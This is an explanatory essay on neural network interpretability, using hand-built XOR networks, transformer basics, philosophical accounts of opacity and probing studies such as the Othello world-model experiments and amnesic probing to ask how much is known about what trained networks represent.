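# What Trained Neural Networks Have Learned: How Much Is Known, and What It Means for Science

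## What is stored inside a trained neural network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small steps of arithmetic. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a medical scan, and the output the probability that the scan shows a tumour. Or the input might be a sentence converted into numbers, and the output the probability of each possible next word. Programmers choose the kind of arithmetic and the order of the steps, but an automatic procedure called training uses examples to set the numbers the program multiplies by. A finished network is therefore a file of numbers, often billions of them, that nobody wrote but anyone with the file can read. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn" in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research that looks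 inside networks.

Scientists now use such networks to predict the shapes of proteins and to look for patterns in mathematics. Their results may rest on a calculation that no one can put into words. How much that matters depends on what people can learn about the file's contents.

### Parameters, activations and training

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers, computes several weighted sums of them, applies a simple fixed function to each sum, and passes the results on. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and each unit in them is called a neuron. The usual fixed function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The function must be nonlinear, because a stack of purely linear layers can't compute anything that a single linear layer couldn't.

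A very small network makes the vocabulary concrete. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in the textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, build one for a task called XOR: the inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 when exactly one input is on. A linear model fails at this, and the best it can do is answer 0.5 every time. Two hidden neurons are enough:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
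h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2·h2

The multipliers and added constants in these lines are the network's parameters, or weights. There are nine, counting the ones and zeros that the notation leaves out, and they stay fixed once training ends. The values that h1 and h2 take for a particular input are activations. With both inputs on, the activations are 2 and 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. The file contains only the parameters, and activations are computed when someone runs the network on an input.

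Training starts from random parameters and reduces the error a little at a time. The standard method goes back to *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986). The method runs an example forward through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and works backward through the layers to calculate how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. Every parameter then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

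Suppose the −2 above were still at −1.5. With both inputs on, the network would output 0.5, where the target is 0. The slope of the squared error is 2 for the output weight on h1 and 1 for the output weight on h2. Subtracting one tenth of each slope from its weight changes the weights from 1 to 0.8 and from −1.5 to −1.6, and the output for that input becomes exactly 0. But the output for a single active input has now dropped from 1 to 0.8, so training on the next example will move the weights partly back, and training repeats such adjustments many thousands of times.

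This procedure doesn't specify what h1 or h2 should be. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the examples specify only what the output layer should produce, and the algorithm has to determine how to use the other layers, which is why they are called "hidden". Any arrangement that produces the right answers is as good as any other.

To test whether a network has learned something general, researchers keep some examples out of training and measure its accuracy on them. In *Feedforward Neural Networks*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) trained a network with 512 hidden neurons (407,050 parameters) on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. It correctly classified 98.4% of the training images and 97.0% of 10,000 held-out images. With further training, held-out accuracy rose to 97.7%, but a second measure, which penalizes confident mistakes, got much worse, so how well a network performs can depend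 on the measure. Held-out data also test only the network's outputs, and only on examples that resemble the training set. They don't show how the network arrives at its answers.

### Two networks with the same behaviour

The network above counts how many inputs are on. Another network of the same size does the same job by taking differences:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

| x1 | x2 | Counting: h1 | Counting: h2 | Counting: y | Difference: h1 | Difference: h2 | Difference: y |
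|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the counting network, h1 is the number of active inputs and h2 is active only when both inputs are, so the output is the count, corrected for that case. In the difference network, h1 stands for "x1 without x2" and h2 for "x2 without x1". The two networks give the same output on every row.

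The two hidden layers preserve different information about the inputs. The counting network has activations (1, 0) when either input is on alone, so its hidden layer does not record which one it was. The difference network's hidden layer does record this, but its activations are (0, 0) whether neither input is on or both are, so someone reading them could not tell those two cases apart.

The two networks agree on every input in the table, but they disagree on others. If both inputs are set to 0.5, the counting network returns 1 and the difference network returns 0. Tests that use only zeros and ones miss this disagreement. One reason to study the inside of a network that passes all its tests is that the way it computes its answers determines what it will do with inputs that nobody tried.

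Training finds both designs. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks to detect whether an odd number of inputs was on, which for two inputs is XOR, and the hidden neurons learned to count the inputs that were on. (In one run with four inputs, they counted the zeros instead.) For a different task, recognising strings of six digits that read the same in both directions, two hidden neurons were enough. Digits in mirror positions had weights of equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetric string cancelled to zero. The same design with two digits and a reversed output is the difference network. Coetzee and Stonick (1996), in *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, later searched for every point where training on XOR with two hidden neurons could stop. Treating relabelled versions as the same, they found 17 distinct kinds, four of which classified all the inputs correctly.

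This freedom extends beyond XOR. In a network without ReLU, one can apply any reversible linear transformation to the hidden layer without changing the outputs, as long as the next layer reverses it. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyzes this case for networks with two linear layers. In the broadest families of solutions, the hidden layer can take almost any form, and the same hidden layer can support different functions.

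Experiments on larger networks give evidence of the same thing. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes 20 pairs of networks with different training histories that were then trained the same way for 10,000 more updates. Their average accuracies ended at 98.6% and 98.5%, but a score for the internal difference left over from the earlier training levelled off well above zero. Their behaviour did not match fully either, as the paired networks still disagreed on 2.7% of examples.

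*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the activity of any hidden neuron can also be drawn as a picture. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended experiment in evolving images. The other was trained in the ordinary way to reproduce the evolved skull. The evolved network builds the skull from a few reusable parts, whereas the trained network scatters the pieces of a single regularity among neurons that also do unrelated things. The comparison shows that networks can produce the same perfect output with very different degrees of internal order. However, drawing one picture is a toy problem, and the paper offers the extension to large models only as a hypothesis.

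Recording a network's internal units can distinguish networks that produce the same outputs in different ways. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares a network that has feedback loops with a simple chain that gives the same outputs at the moment of measurement. No number of trials that measure only inputs and outputs can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials. The counting and difference networks can be distinguished by reading either hidden neuron once with both inputs on.

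That works because somebody already knew the two candidates. Usually there is no such list, and the parameters are not whole numbers. Poole and Mackworth wrote a network by hand, with only two hidden neurons, for the rule "if x then y, else z", then trained one of the same shape on the same task. The hand-written version has a neuron ReLU(−x + z), which is active only when z is on without x. The corresponding neuron in the trained network is ReLU(2.47·x + 0.0000236·y − 2.74·z + 2.74). It takes some work to see that this neuron makes the same distinction in reverse, being active except when z is on without x. Another run could give quite different weights. Poole and Mackworth remark that easy-to-explain weights "do not arise in practice".

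### What counts as a representation

Whether a neuron "stands for" something depends on what is meant by "representation". In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish several meanings of the term used in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. In the loosest sense, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter meaning requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a form that later steps could use. The retina's output, for example, contains the identity of an object, but the brain must process it a good deal before that identity is easy to read off. The strictest meaning requires that the system actually use the information.

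Here, a representation is a pattern of activations that carries information about something and that the network uses as information about that thing. The second condition, use, matters most for the question of what a network has learned. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar criterion from the philosopher Harding, which requires the system to use the information to perform a particular task. The paper objects that tying representations to single tasks makes them less general, and so less useful in explanations, but it keeps a condition about the role that the information plays.

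The difference network shows why researchers need to check separately whether a network uses the information it contains. Its hidden layer carries information about which input is on, in a form that is very easy to read. But the output weights are equal, so replacing the activations for "only x1" with those for "only x2" doesn't change the answer. The output depends only on whether the inputs differ. A researcher who stopped after finding the information in the hidden layer would have wrongly concluded that the network uses it.

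Several interpretations of a network may fit the evidence even when researchers can see and change everything in it. In the counting network, h2 could mean "both inputs are on" or "the amount by which the count exceeds one", since the two are the same on all four permitted inputs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR and searched all its subnetworks. They found 85 circuits (sets of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation) that reproduced the behaviour perfectly on their own, and each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms, they found perfect matches for both in tests that altered activations and compared the effects.

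With only four possible inputs, there are very few chances to rule out a wrong explanation, so these counts may overstate the problem for networks with richer tasks. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Still, access to every number in the network was not enough to determine a single explanation.

### Transformers

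Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. It then updates these lists through a series of layers, each with two parts, attention and a neuron layer (often called an "MLP"). Attention moves information between positions. For each token, the network computes how much to draw from each of the others and adds in a mixture in those proportions. The neuron layer works on each position separately, using weighted sums and a bend much like those in the XOR networks, but with thousands of neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly routes and combines information, while the neuron layers often transform it and retrieve facts.

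The other new thing is the way these parts connect. Neither part replaces the list at a token's position. Each adds its result to what is already there:

new list = old list + attention output + neuron-layer output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's initial list plus everything that earlier layers have added, so researchers can split it into contributions from individual parts, but later layers receive only the total. The arithmetic gives no position in the list a special role, so a representation can be a direction, which is a particular combination of many numbers, instead of a single entry. The network may use more of these directions than the list has entries, a hypothesis known as superposition.

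### What "black box" runs together

People who call a network a black box may mean that nobody can see the numbers inside it, that nobody knows what those numbers represent, or that nobody can explain the network's behaviour as a whole. These complaints need separate answers.

Anyone who has a trained network's file can read every parameter and record every activation, though a company may keep its model's file private. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, therefore calls networks fully transparent in a mathematical sense, even if they have billions of weights.

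Finding out what the numbers represent takes research, which can succeed for one part of a network and fail for another. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal in language models. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that they can strengthen or weaken to make a model more or less likely to refuse a request. This is good evidence that the direction is related to refusal, but it does not establish that the model represents refusal only there or only in that way.

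Explaining the whole behaviour also requires showing how all the relevant representations combine to produce the outputs, and that no other route through the network contributes. This is possible for the XOR networks. According to the survey, explanations of large models often capture one pathway and miss others, and most methods for tracing circuits explain the choice of only a single token, though the behaviour of interest may span many.

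The claim people make about learned representations has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that they are effectively unknown, because the parameters can be inspected but no one can translate them into statements about the world that the network models. Duede comes close to this in calling the logic of networks "largely semantically unintelligible". The weak version is that they are partly known, in that researchers have identified some representations in some networks and confirmed by intervention that the networks use them, but much of what a large model has learned still lacks a reliable description.

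## Why is it said that nobody knows what a network has learned?

The philosophers who defend the strong version accept that anyone with the file can read the weights, but they doubt that reading them tells anyone much. For example, the digit classifier with 407,050 parameters does about 407,000 multiplications to classify a single image. A person doing one multiplication per second would need nearly five days without a break to reproduce its answer. After checking every step, that person still couldn't say what about the image made the classifier answer 7 rather than 1.

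### What "opaque" means

Discussions usually start with a definition that Paul Humphreys gave for computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they do not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", the parts that matter for knowledge, at that time. It is *essentially* opaque if they could never know them all because of the kind of being they are. Humphreys thought that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because they run too many steps too fast for anyone to follow.

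The plain definition is weaker than it sounds. It applies at a particular time, so a process that is opaque today may not be opaque next year. It also contains the word "all", so one unknown element is enough to make a process opaque. A network could meet this definition even if researchers understood most of what it represents. When Duede restates Humphreys, he keeps only the stronger form, which requires that it be impossible for a scientist to know all the relevant factors.

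Claus Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that it isn't clear which elements count as relevant. If they are large steps, there are few enough that a scientist can know how each came out. Single additions are far too numerous to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Networks raise the same difficulty, since a layer-by-layer description is too coarse to be useful and a list of the 407,000 multiplications is too fine. Beisbart proposes to treat opacity as a matter of degree, so that a method is more opaque the harder it is for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. On that reading, research can reduce a network's opacity.

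### Algorithm, structure and run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data. A person can have any one of these without the others.

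People can state the counting network's rule for XOR, say what each neuron contributes to it, and list the activations for any input.

People wrote the algorithm that trains a large network, but they don't know the algorithm that training produced, so the network lacks functional transparency. Its structure is also hard to understand. Programmers can usually map a program's parts and how they interact, but Creel points out that such a map helps little when the parts are as tiny, simple and numerous as neurons. Researchers can trace every neuron's response to an image and still not know how much each contributed to the result.

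Run transparency is easier to get. To find out what an image classifier had learned about dumbbells, Google researchers started with random noise and repeatedly changed it to make the classifier more likely to label it "dumbbell." The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with arms lifting them. The researchers guessed that the training photographs had rarely shown a dumbbell without an arm. Creel counts this as run transparency because it revealed something about the data that could not be seen from the network's correct answers. It did not locate the fault in particular neurons. In such cases, she says, researchers typically retrain the network on better pictures rather than edit the existing one.

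Creel argues against giving up on transparency. She thinks people can often get the kind they need for a particular purpose even when they can't get all three kinds.

John Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, is more pessimistic about networks. He grades systems by how well a person can understand them. A system is tractable if a computer can run it, which is true of every working program. It is intelligible if an expert can inspect the parts and see how they relate inputs to outputs, even if only a bit at a time. It is fathomable if a person can take in the whole system at once and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Simple linear regression, which predicts with a weighted sum, meets all three standards. Random forests, which combine the votes of many flowcharts, are intelligible but not fathomable. Deep networks are only tractable, and Zerilli says the same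 of human beings.

Zerilli argues that networks are opaque because they are both nonlinear and very large, so nobody can disentangle the effects of inputs that interact. He calls this opacity "in principle", but his reason is that disentangling the effects is "practically impossible", and better tools can remove a practical obstacle. His better argument draws on the vision scientist David Marr, who thought that some problems have a tidy step-by-step theory, while others are solved by many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". If a trained network is like that, any accurate account of it would be about as large as the network itself.

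This is the best argument for the strong claim, because better tools wouldn't help if there were no short rule to find. But whether a given network has a short rule is an empirical question. Each of the XOR networks has a one-sentence description that covers every permitted input.

### How it learned and what it learned

The philosopher Florian Boge divides the opacity of deep learning differently. *How-opacity* concerns how a network changes in response to data. *What-opacity* concerns what the network learned, meaning which properties of the data account for its success. Boge thinks that how-opacity is continuous with the opacity of simulations, but that what-opacity is new.

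A climate modeller turns ideas about oceans and clouds into code. The program may become too complicated to follow, but it computes its results from its starting values using code that people wrote with the climate in mind. The designers of a neural network decide what the inputs and outputs mean, but they assign no meaning to anything in between. Training can then find a complicated property of the data that nobody put there on purpose, and the network's predictions may depend on it.

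Boge's main example comes from particle physics. Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014) trained several kinds of model to separate interesting collisions from background ones. Some models received only basic measurements, such as the momentum of a particle's track. Others also received quantities that physicists calculate from these, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before reaching the detector. The extra quantities greatly improved the shallow networks and boosted decision trees, but only modestly improved the deep network, which did best with or without them. The researchers concluded that the deep network had learned the information in those quantities on its own.

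Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2018) then asked which quantities such a network relies on. They reweighted the data so that one quantity no longer carried any information, and measured how far performance fell. For one hypothetical particle, removing the mass left the network unable to tell signal from background. For another, performance fell to chance only when they also removed a quantity related to the angles of the outgoing particles. The physicists never needed to follow the training, and Boge uses their study to show that researchers can investigate what a network learned without studying how it learned.

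The same study is evidence that people can reduce what-opacity, at least as far as finding out which information a network needs. Boge replies that the data came from simulations of well-understood physics, so the researchers already knew which quantities to try. If a network relied on something physicists had no concept for, they might not know what to remove. This seriously limits the search for unfamiliar content, but not for content that scientists can already describe.

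Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist who also works in philosophy, makes a similar distinction. A network is *training-opaque* if experts can't say, on inspection, how its parameters came from its training data, and *inference-opaque* if they can't say why it gives a certain output for a certain input. Søgaard tries to find what causes each kind of opacity by starting with a model that everyone considers transparent, such as a small decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions), and adding one property of deep networks at a time.

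| Property added | A case that bears on it | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size: very many parameters | A flowchart with a million nested conditions | Yes | No |
| Continuity: values on a continuous scale | A rule with cut-offs for height and age | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Tax brackets | No | No |
| Instrumentality: inner values with no assigned meaning | A rule that uses mass, worked out from volume and density | No | No |
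| Incrementality: learning from small batches in sequence | A two-parameter network whose batch order nobody kept | No | Yes, unless the order provably makes no difference |

These results count against Zerilli's emphasis on nonlinearity, since random forests aren't linear either and Zerilli lists them as intelligible. The results also make Søgaard doubt that networks have their own kind of opacity, because other learning methods produce models that are large, built from parts without assigned meanings, and trained in batches. He says that if what-opacity is unique to networks, it must differ somehow from inference-opacity, but he does not try to work out how. Boge's contrast between networks and simulations is fairly convincing, but it does much less to distinguish networks from other methods that fit a big model to data.

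Size alone doesn't make something hard to describe, since one sentence can describe a multiplication table with a million entries. Søgaard's argument is about problems that have no such compact solution, the kind Marr described. Researchers can sometimes shrink a network considerably with little loss of accuracy, but by Søgaard's reckoning, removing 95% of the parameters from a million-parameter network still leaves 50,000, so shrinking alone won't make it readable. A useful summary has to leave things out, and the more it leaves out, the less faithful it is likely to be.

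Søgaard also suggests that no small model is inference-opaque. Whether that is true depends on what it takes to "say why". Anyone can follow the arithmetic of a tiny XOR network, but Méloux and colleagues found hundreds of interpretations for each circuit in the small network they searched.

### Doing a job and standing for something

Someone might work out a network's algorithm and still not know whether its parts correspond to anything in the world. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) argues that the word "representation" obscures this distinction. In the functional sense, common in AI and neuroscience, a representation is a pattern of activity that serves a function inside the system. In the relational sense, common in the philosophy of science, a model represents a target by resembling it or corresponding to it. A pattern that a network uses to predict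 rain is a representation in the functional sense, but that doesn't establish that it stands for humidity or anything else in the atmosphere.

Duede accepts that networks have functional representations, and that a network as a whole represents its target because people have fixed what its inputs and outputs stand for. But he argues that there is no good reason to think its hidden neurons and weights stand for particular parts of that target. He compares networks to a model of fluids in which everything sits on a two-dimensional grid and time advances in discrete steps. The model reproduces the large-scale patterns of flow, but it would be a serious mistake to think that real water has such a grid.

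One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts the formation energy of materials. The researchers who built it found that the first layer's activations grouped chemical elements much as the periodic table does, while later layers seemed to reflect interactions between elements. They took this as a sign that the network had learned some chemistry. Duede replies that they had assumed the layers contained such knowledge and then read it into the patterns. He makes a similar objection to heat maps that mark the parts of a picture a classifier is most sensitive to. Classifiers often rely on shortcuts, such as the blurred backgrounds of wildlife photographs, so a map that highlights an eagle's beak and white head may not show that the network has learned what eagles look like.

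These are good reasons to distrust a pattern that only looks right. Duede's other main argument is weaker. He argues that if every neuron helps represent everything, then retraining the network, or changing one training example, alters what each neuron contributes, so there is no good reason to expect any single neuron to have a definite meaning. But neurons have different roles in the counting and difference networks, and the roles are definite in each. A meaning that depends on the accidents of training can still be found, and it may belong to a combination of neurons.

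Duede writes that opacity prevents people from settling directly whether networks have detailed representations, so they have to rely on other evidence. He stops short of saying that such representations are absent. His position is more careful than the strong claim, and new evidence could change it.

### Does it matter that nobody wrote it?

In his earlier paper, Duede reports that, on Creel's account, it is impossible to know which algorithm a network implements "precisely because the algorithm is developed autonomously during training". This inference would make our ignorance of what networks have learned permanent.

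Creel makes a milder claim, that a program produced by machine learning "may fail" to be functionally transparent if its algorithm developed without a programmer. Her example is genetic programming, in which programs compete and the winners are mixed and mutated. Her reason is that the resulting algorithms are often long, complex and unintuitive, which is a fact about the algorithms themselves and not about how they were produced. She adds that programs written by people can also be functionally opaque. Climate models, for example, accumulate local fixes that make the code work for no principled reason, until nobody can say exactly what algorithm the whole model follows.

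The lack of an author doesn't rule out understanding a network either. Søgaard notes that training starts from random parameters, so there is a tiny chance that the random draw produces exactly the numbers another network reached after long training. The two files would be identical, and a reader could work out the same things from either, so how the numbers arose can't determine whether the network can be understood. Likewise, if training arrived at the exact weights of the textbook's hand-built counting network, the explanation of the hand-built network would fit the trained one word for word. Rumelhart and colleagues recognised counting in networks that nobody had programmed to count.

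The inference requires a further premise, that only the person who designed an algorithm can know it. But nobody designed the heart, and people still found out that it pumps blood. The comparison with nature has limits, and Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, rejects the idea that standard accounts of scientific explanation apply to deep networks just as they would to any natural phenomenon. Even so, the heart is enough to show that people can discover how something works when nobody designed it.

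A trained network does take more work to understand than a program someone wrote. A program's variable names, comments and stated purpose suggest what each part is for. A trained network has none of these, so researchers have to come up with candidate explanations themselves. This makes ignorance likely, though not inevitable, when a network is large and few people have studied it.

### What would refute the strong claim

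The claim comes in several strengths, and the evidence that would refute it differs accordingly.

- **No one can recover an algorithm that training produced.** A single trained network would refute this, if researchers worked out its whole algorithm and used it to predict the network's outputs on untried inputs, including its mistakes. It would say little about networks with billions of parameters.
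- **Nothing inside a large network has a known role.** To refute this, researchers would have to identify a pattern in a large network, predict what changing it will do to the output, and turn out to be right. Changes of similar size to other patterns should not have the same effect.
- **Hidden patterns don't stand for anything in the world.** Here the pattern would have to track a quantity in the system under study even when its usual companions are missing, such as an eagle against a sharp background. It would help if the pattern appeared again after retraining.
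- **People can find only what they already have a concept for.** Someone would have to extract an unfamiliar property from a network, describe it, and confirm by independent measurement that it exists.

High accuracy on held-out data isn't enough for any of these. The strong claim would gain support if accurate descriptions of networks kept growing until they were at least as long as the weights, or if researchers kept failing to find interventions that could decide between rival descriptions.

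## What can a probe reveal about a network's internal states?

To show that a pattern inside a network has a known role, researchers usually start by using a probe to look for a candidate pattern. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses that information.

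### How probing works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations distinguish nouns from verbs. They run the model on a few thousand sentences and save the list of activations at one layer for every word. They label each word as a noun, a verb or something else, and then fit a classifier that receives only the saved activations:

prediction = softmax(W·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W and b are the probe's parameters, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts W and b but does not change the network. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on held-out words.

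This probe is linear, meaning that each score is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant. The restriction is deliberate, because a layer can't contain more information about the input than the input itself does, and a powerful enough probe could work out a great deal from the raw text without the network. A linear probe finds only information that is already in a simple form. The counting network's hidden layer, for example, adds no information about the inputs, but it lets a linear probe read off the XOR answer.

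### The Othello experiments

The best-known use of probes involves Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

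Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves in *Emergent World Representations*. Each game was a list of squares, and the network learned only to predict the next one, without being given the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

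Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer, compared with 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer of their own had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

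To test whether the network used this representation, the researchers picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc there. They then let the network finish its calculation and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves omitted. The method also worked on boards that legal play can never reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network uses the representation, since a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce the right moves for a different board.

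The conclusion about linear form was wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move. Linear probes for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes for black and white stayed at about 75%. Always choosing the most common colour for a given square at a given move scored 61.8%.

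The reason is again XOR. As long as no player has had to pass, a disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd turn or "yours" on an even one. Colour therefore depends on whether two facts match, which only a probe with a hidden layer can compute. Li's more powerful probes were thus computing part of the result themselves by translating ownership into colour.

The right labels also made intervention simpler. When Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the activations to change a disc's owner, errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. When they added the "empty" direction to erase a disc, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

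The board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. From about halfway through a game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler rule may be enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. But changing the board representation still changed the predictions in those positions, so the network may be combining several methods.

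### What later Othello studies found

Later papers have found the linear code in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports it even in a network with a single layer, and *MetaOthello* (2026) finds it in networks trained on several variants of the rules at once.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, avoided probes, partly because probes can pick up accidental correlations. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and looked for linear maps that would turn one model's activations into another's. The aligned activations were very similar, which they take as more direct evidence that the models learn the board. This evidence would be weaker without the interventions, since two models could also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the board. However, after training on all the random games, the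 trained models' illegal-move rate was below 0.1% for one move but between 2.8% and 6.2% when they had to produce two in a row.

Even if a probe can read the board from a network's activations, the network doesn't necessarily follow the rules consistently. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability Li's network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. They also cite work by Vafa and colleagues on the version trained on about 140,000 human games, which may predict a move after one sequence and reject it after another that leads to the same board. Li had already reported worse results for this version, with 5.17% illegal moves and a best probe error of 9.4%. A later section describes the inductive bias probe, which tests how a network extrapolates instead of reading its activations.

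### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn to solve the task from clues in the activations that have little to do with the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45 and kept it fixed. If "dog" happened to get tag 12, then every "dog" in the data counted as a 12. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorizing its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

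selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could have got most of its score by memorizing words. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

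Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probes were more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify from it.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that the representation may help a probe even on a control task with random labels. In its experiments, the method that other tests rated as the most selective scored 74.48% on the control task, which would have made it the least selective. A low selectivity score therefore suggests a problem with a probe but doesn't prove there is one.

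Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help when copied into another run. Activations from earlier positions help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than the control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

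Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asks instead how well a probe could do without the network. A "floor" is the score that a simple description of the input achieves, and a "ceiling" is the best score possible from the full input. The useful number is how far the probe gets from one to the other:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe on the language model Llama-2 predicts the coordinates of places around the world from their names, explaining 91% of the variation. Counts of short letter sequences in the names explain 61%, so the probe accounts for (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 77%, of the variation that spelling leaves unexplained. For places within New York City, a probe explains 36%, only slightly more than the 33% explained by spelling, so its result is no evidence that the model contains a map of the city. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and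 social status do no better than a classifier that reads the conversation.

Garg also rechecked Othello using a floor based only on who placed each disc, ignoring all later flips. This floor gets 80% of squares right, compared with 74% for the linear black-and-white probe. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe gets 99%, recovering 92% of the gap above its own floor, which is good evidence that the network tracks flips.

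### Does the network use what the probe finds?

One way to find out is to remove the information and see whether the output changes. If w is the probe's direction, the following formula removes the part of the activations that lies along it:

new h = h − (h·w / w·w) w

In the difference network, a probe with w = (1, −1) separates "only x1", which has activations (1, 0), from "only x2", which has (0, 1). Removing the direction (1, −1) changes both to (0.5, 0.5), so no probe can tell them apart, but the output, h1 + h2, is still 1 in both cases. Removing the direction (1, 1) instead changes the output from 1 to 0, because the network uses the sum.

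Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this idea to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. A large network may contain the same information in many directions, so they trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

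| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe can easily read both properties, but only removing part of speech hurt BERT's word predictions. Supplying the missing parts of speech and retraining the output step brought accuracy back up to 97.3%, so the damage probably came from losing that information. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had no clear relation to how much removing a property hurt the predictions.

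The phrase result comes from tests in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as it mostly is during BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier layer than the one they altered.

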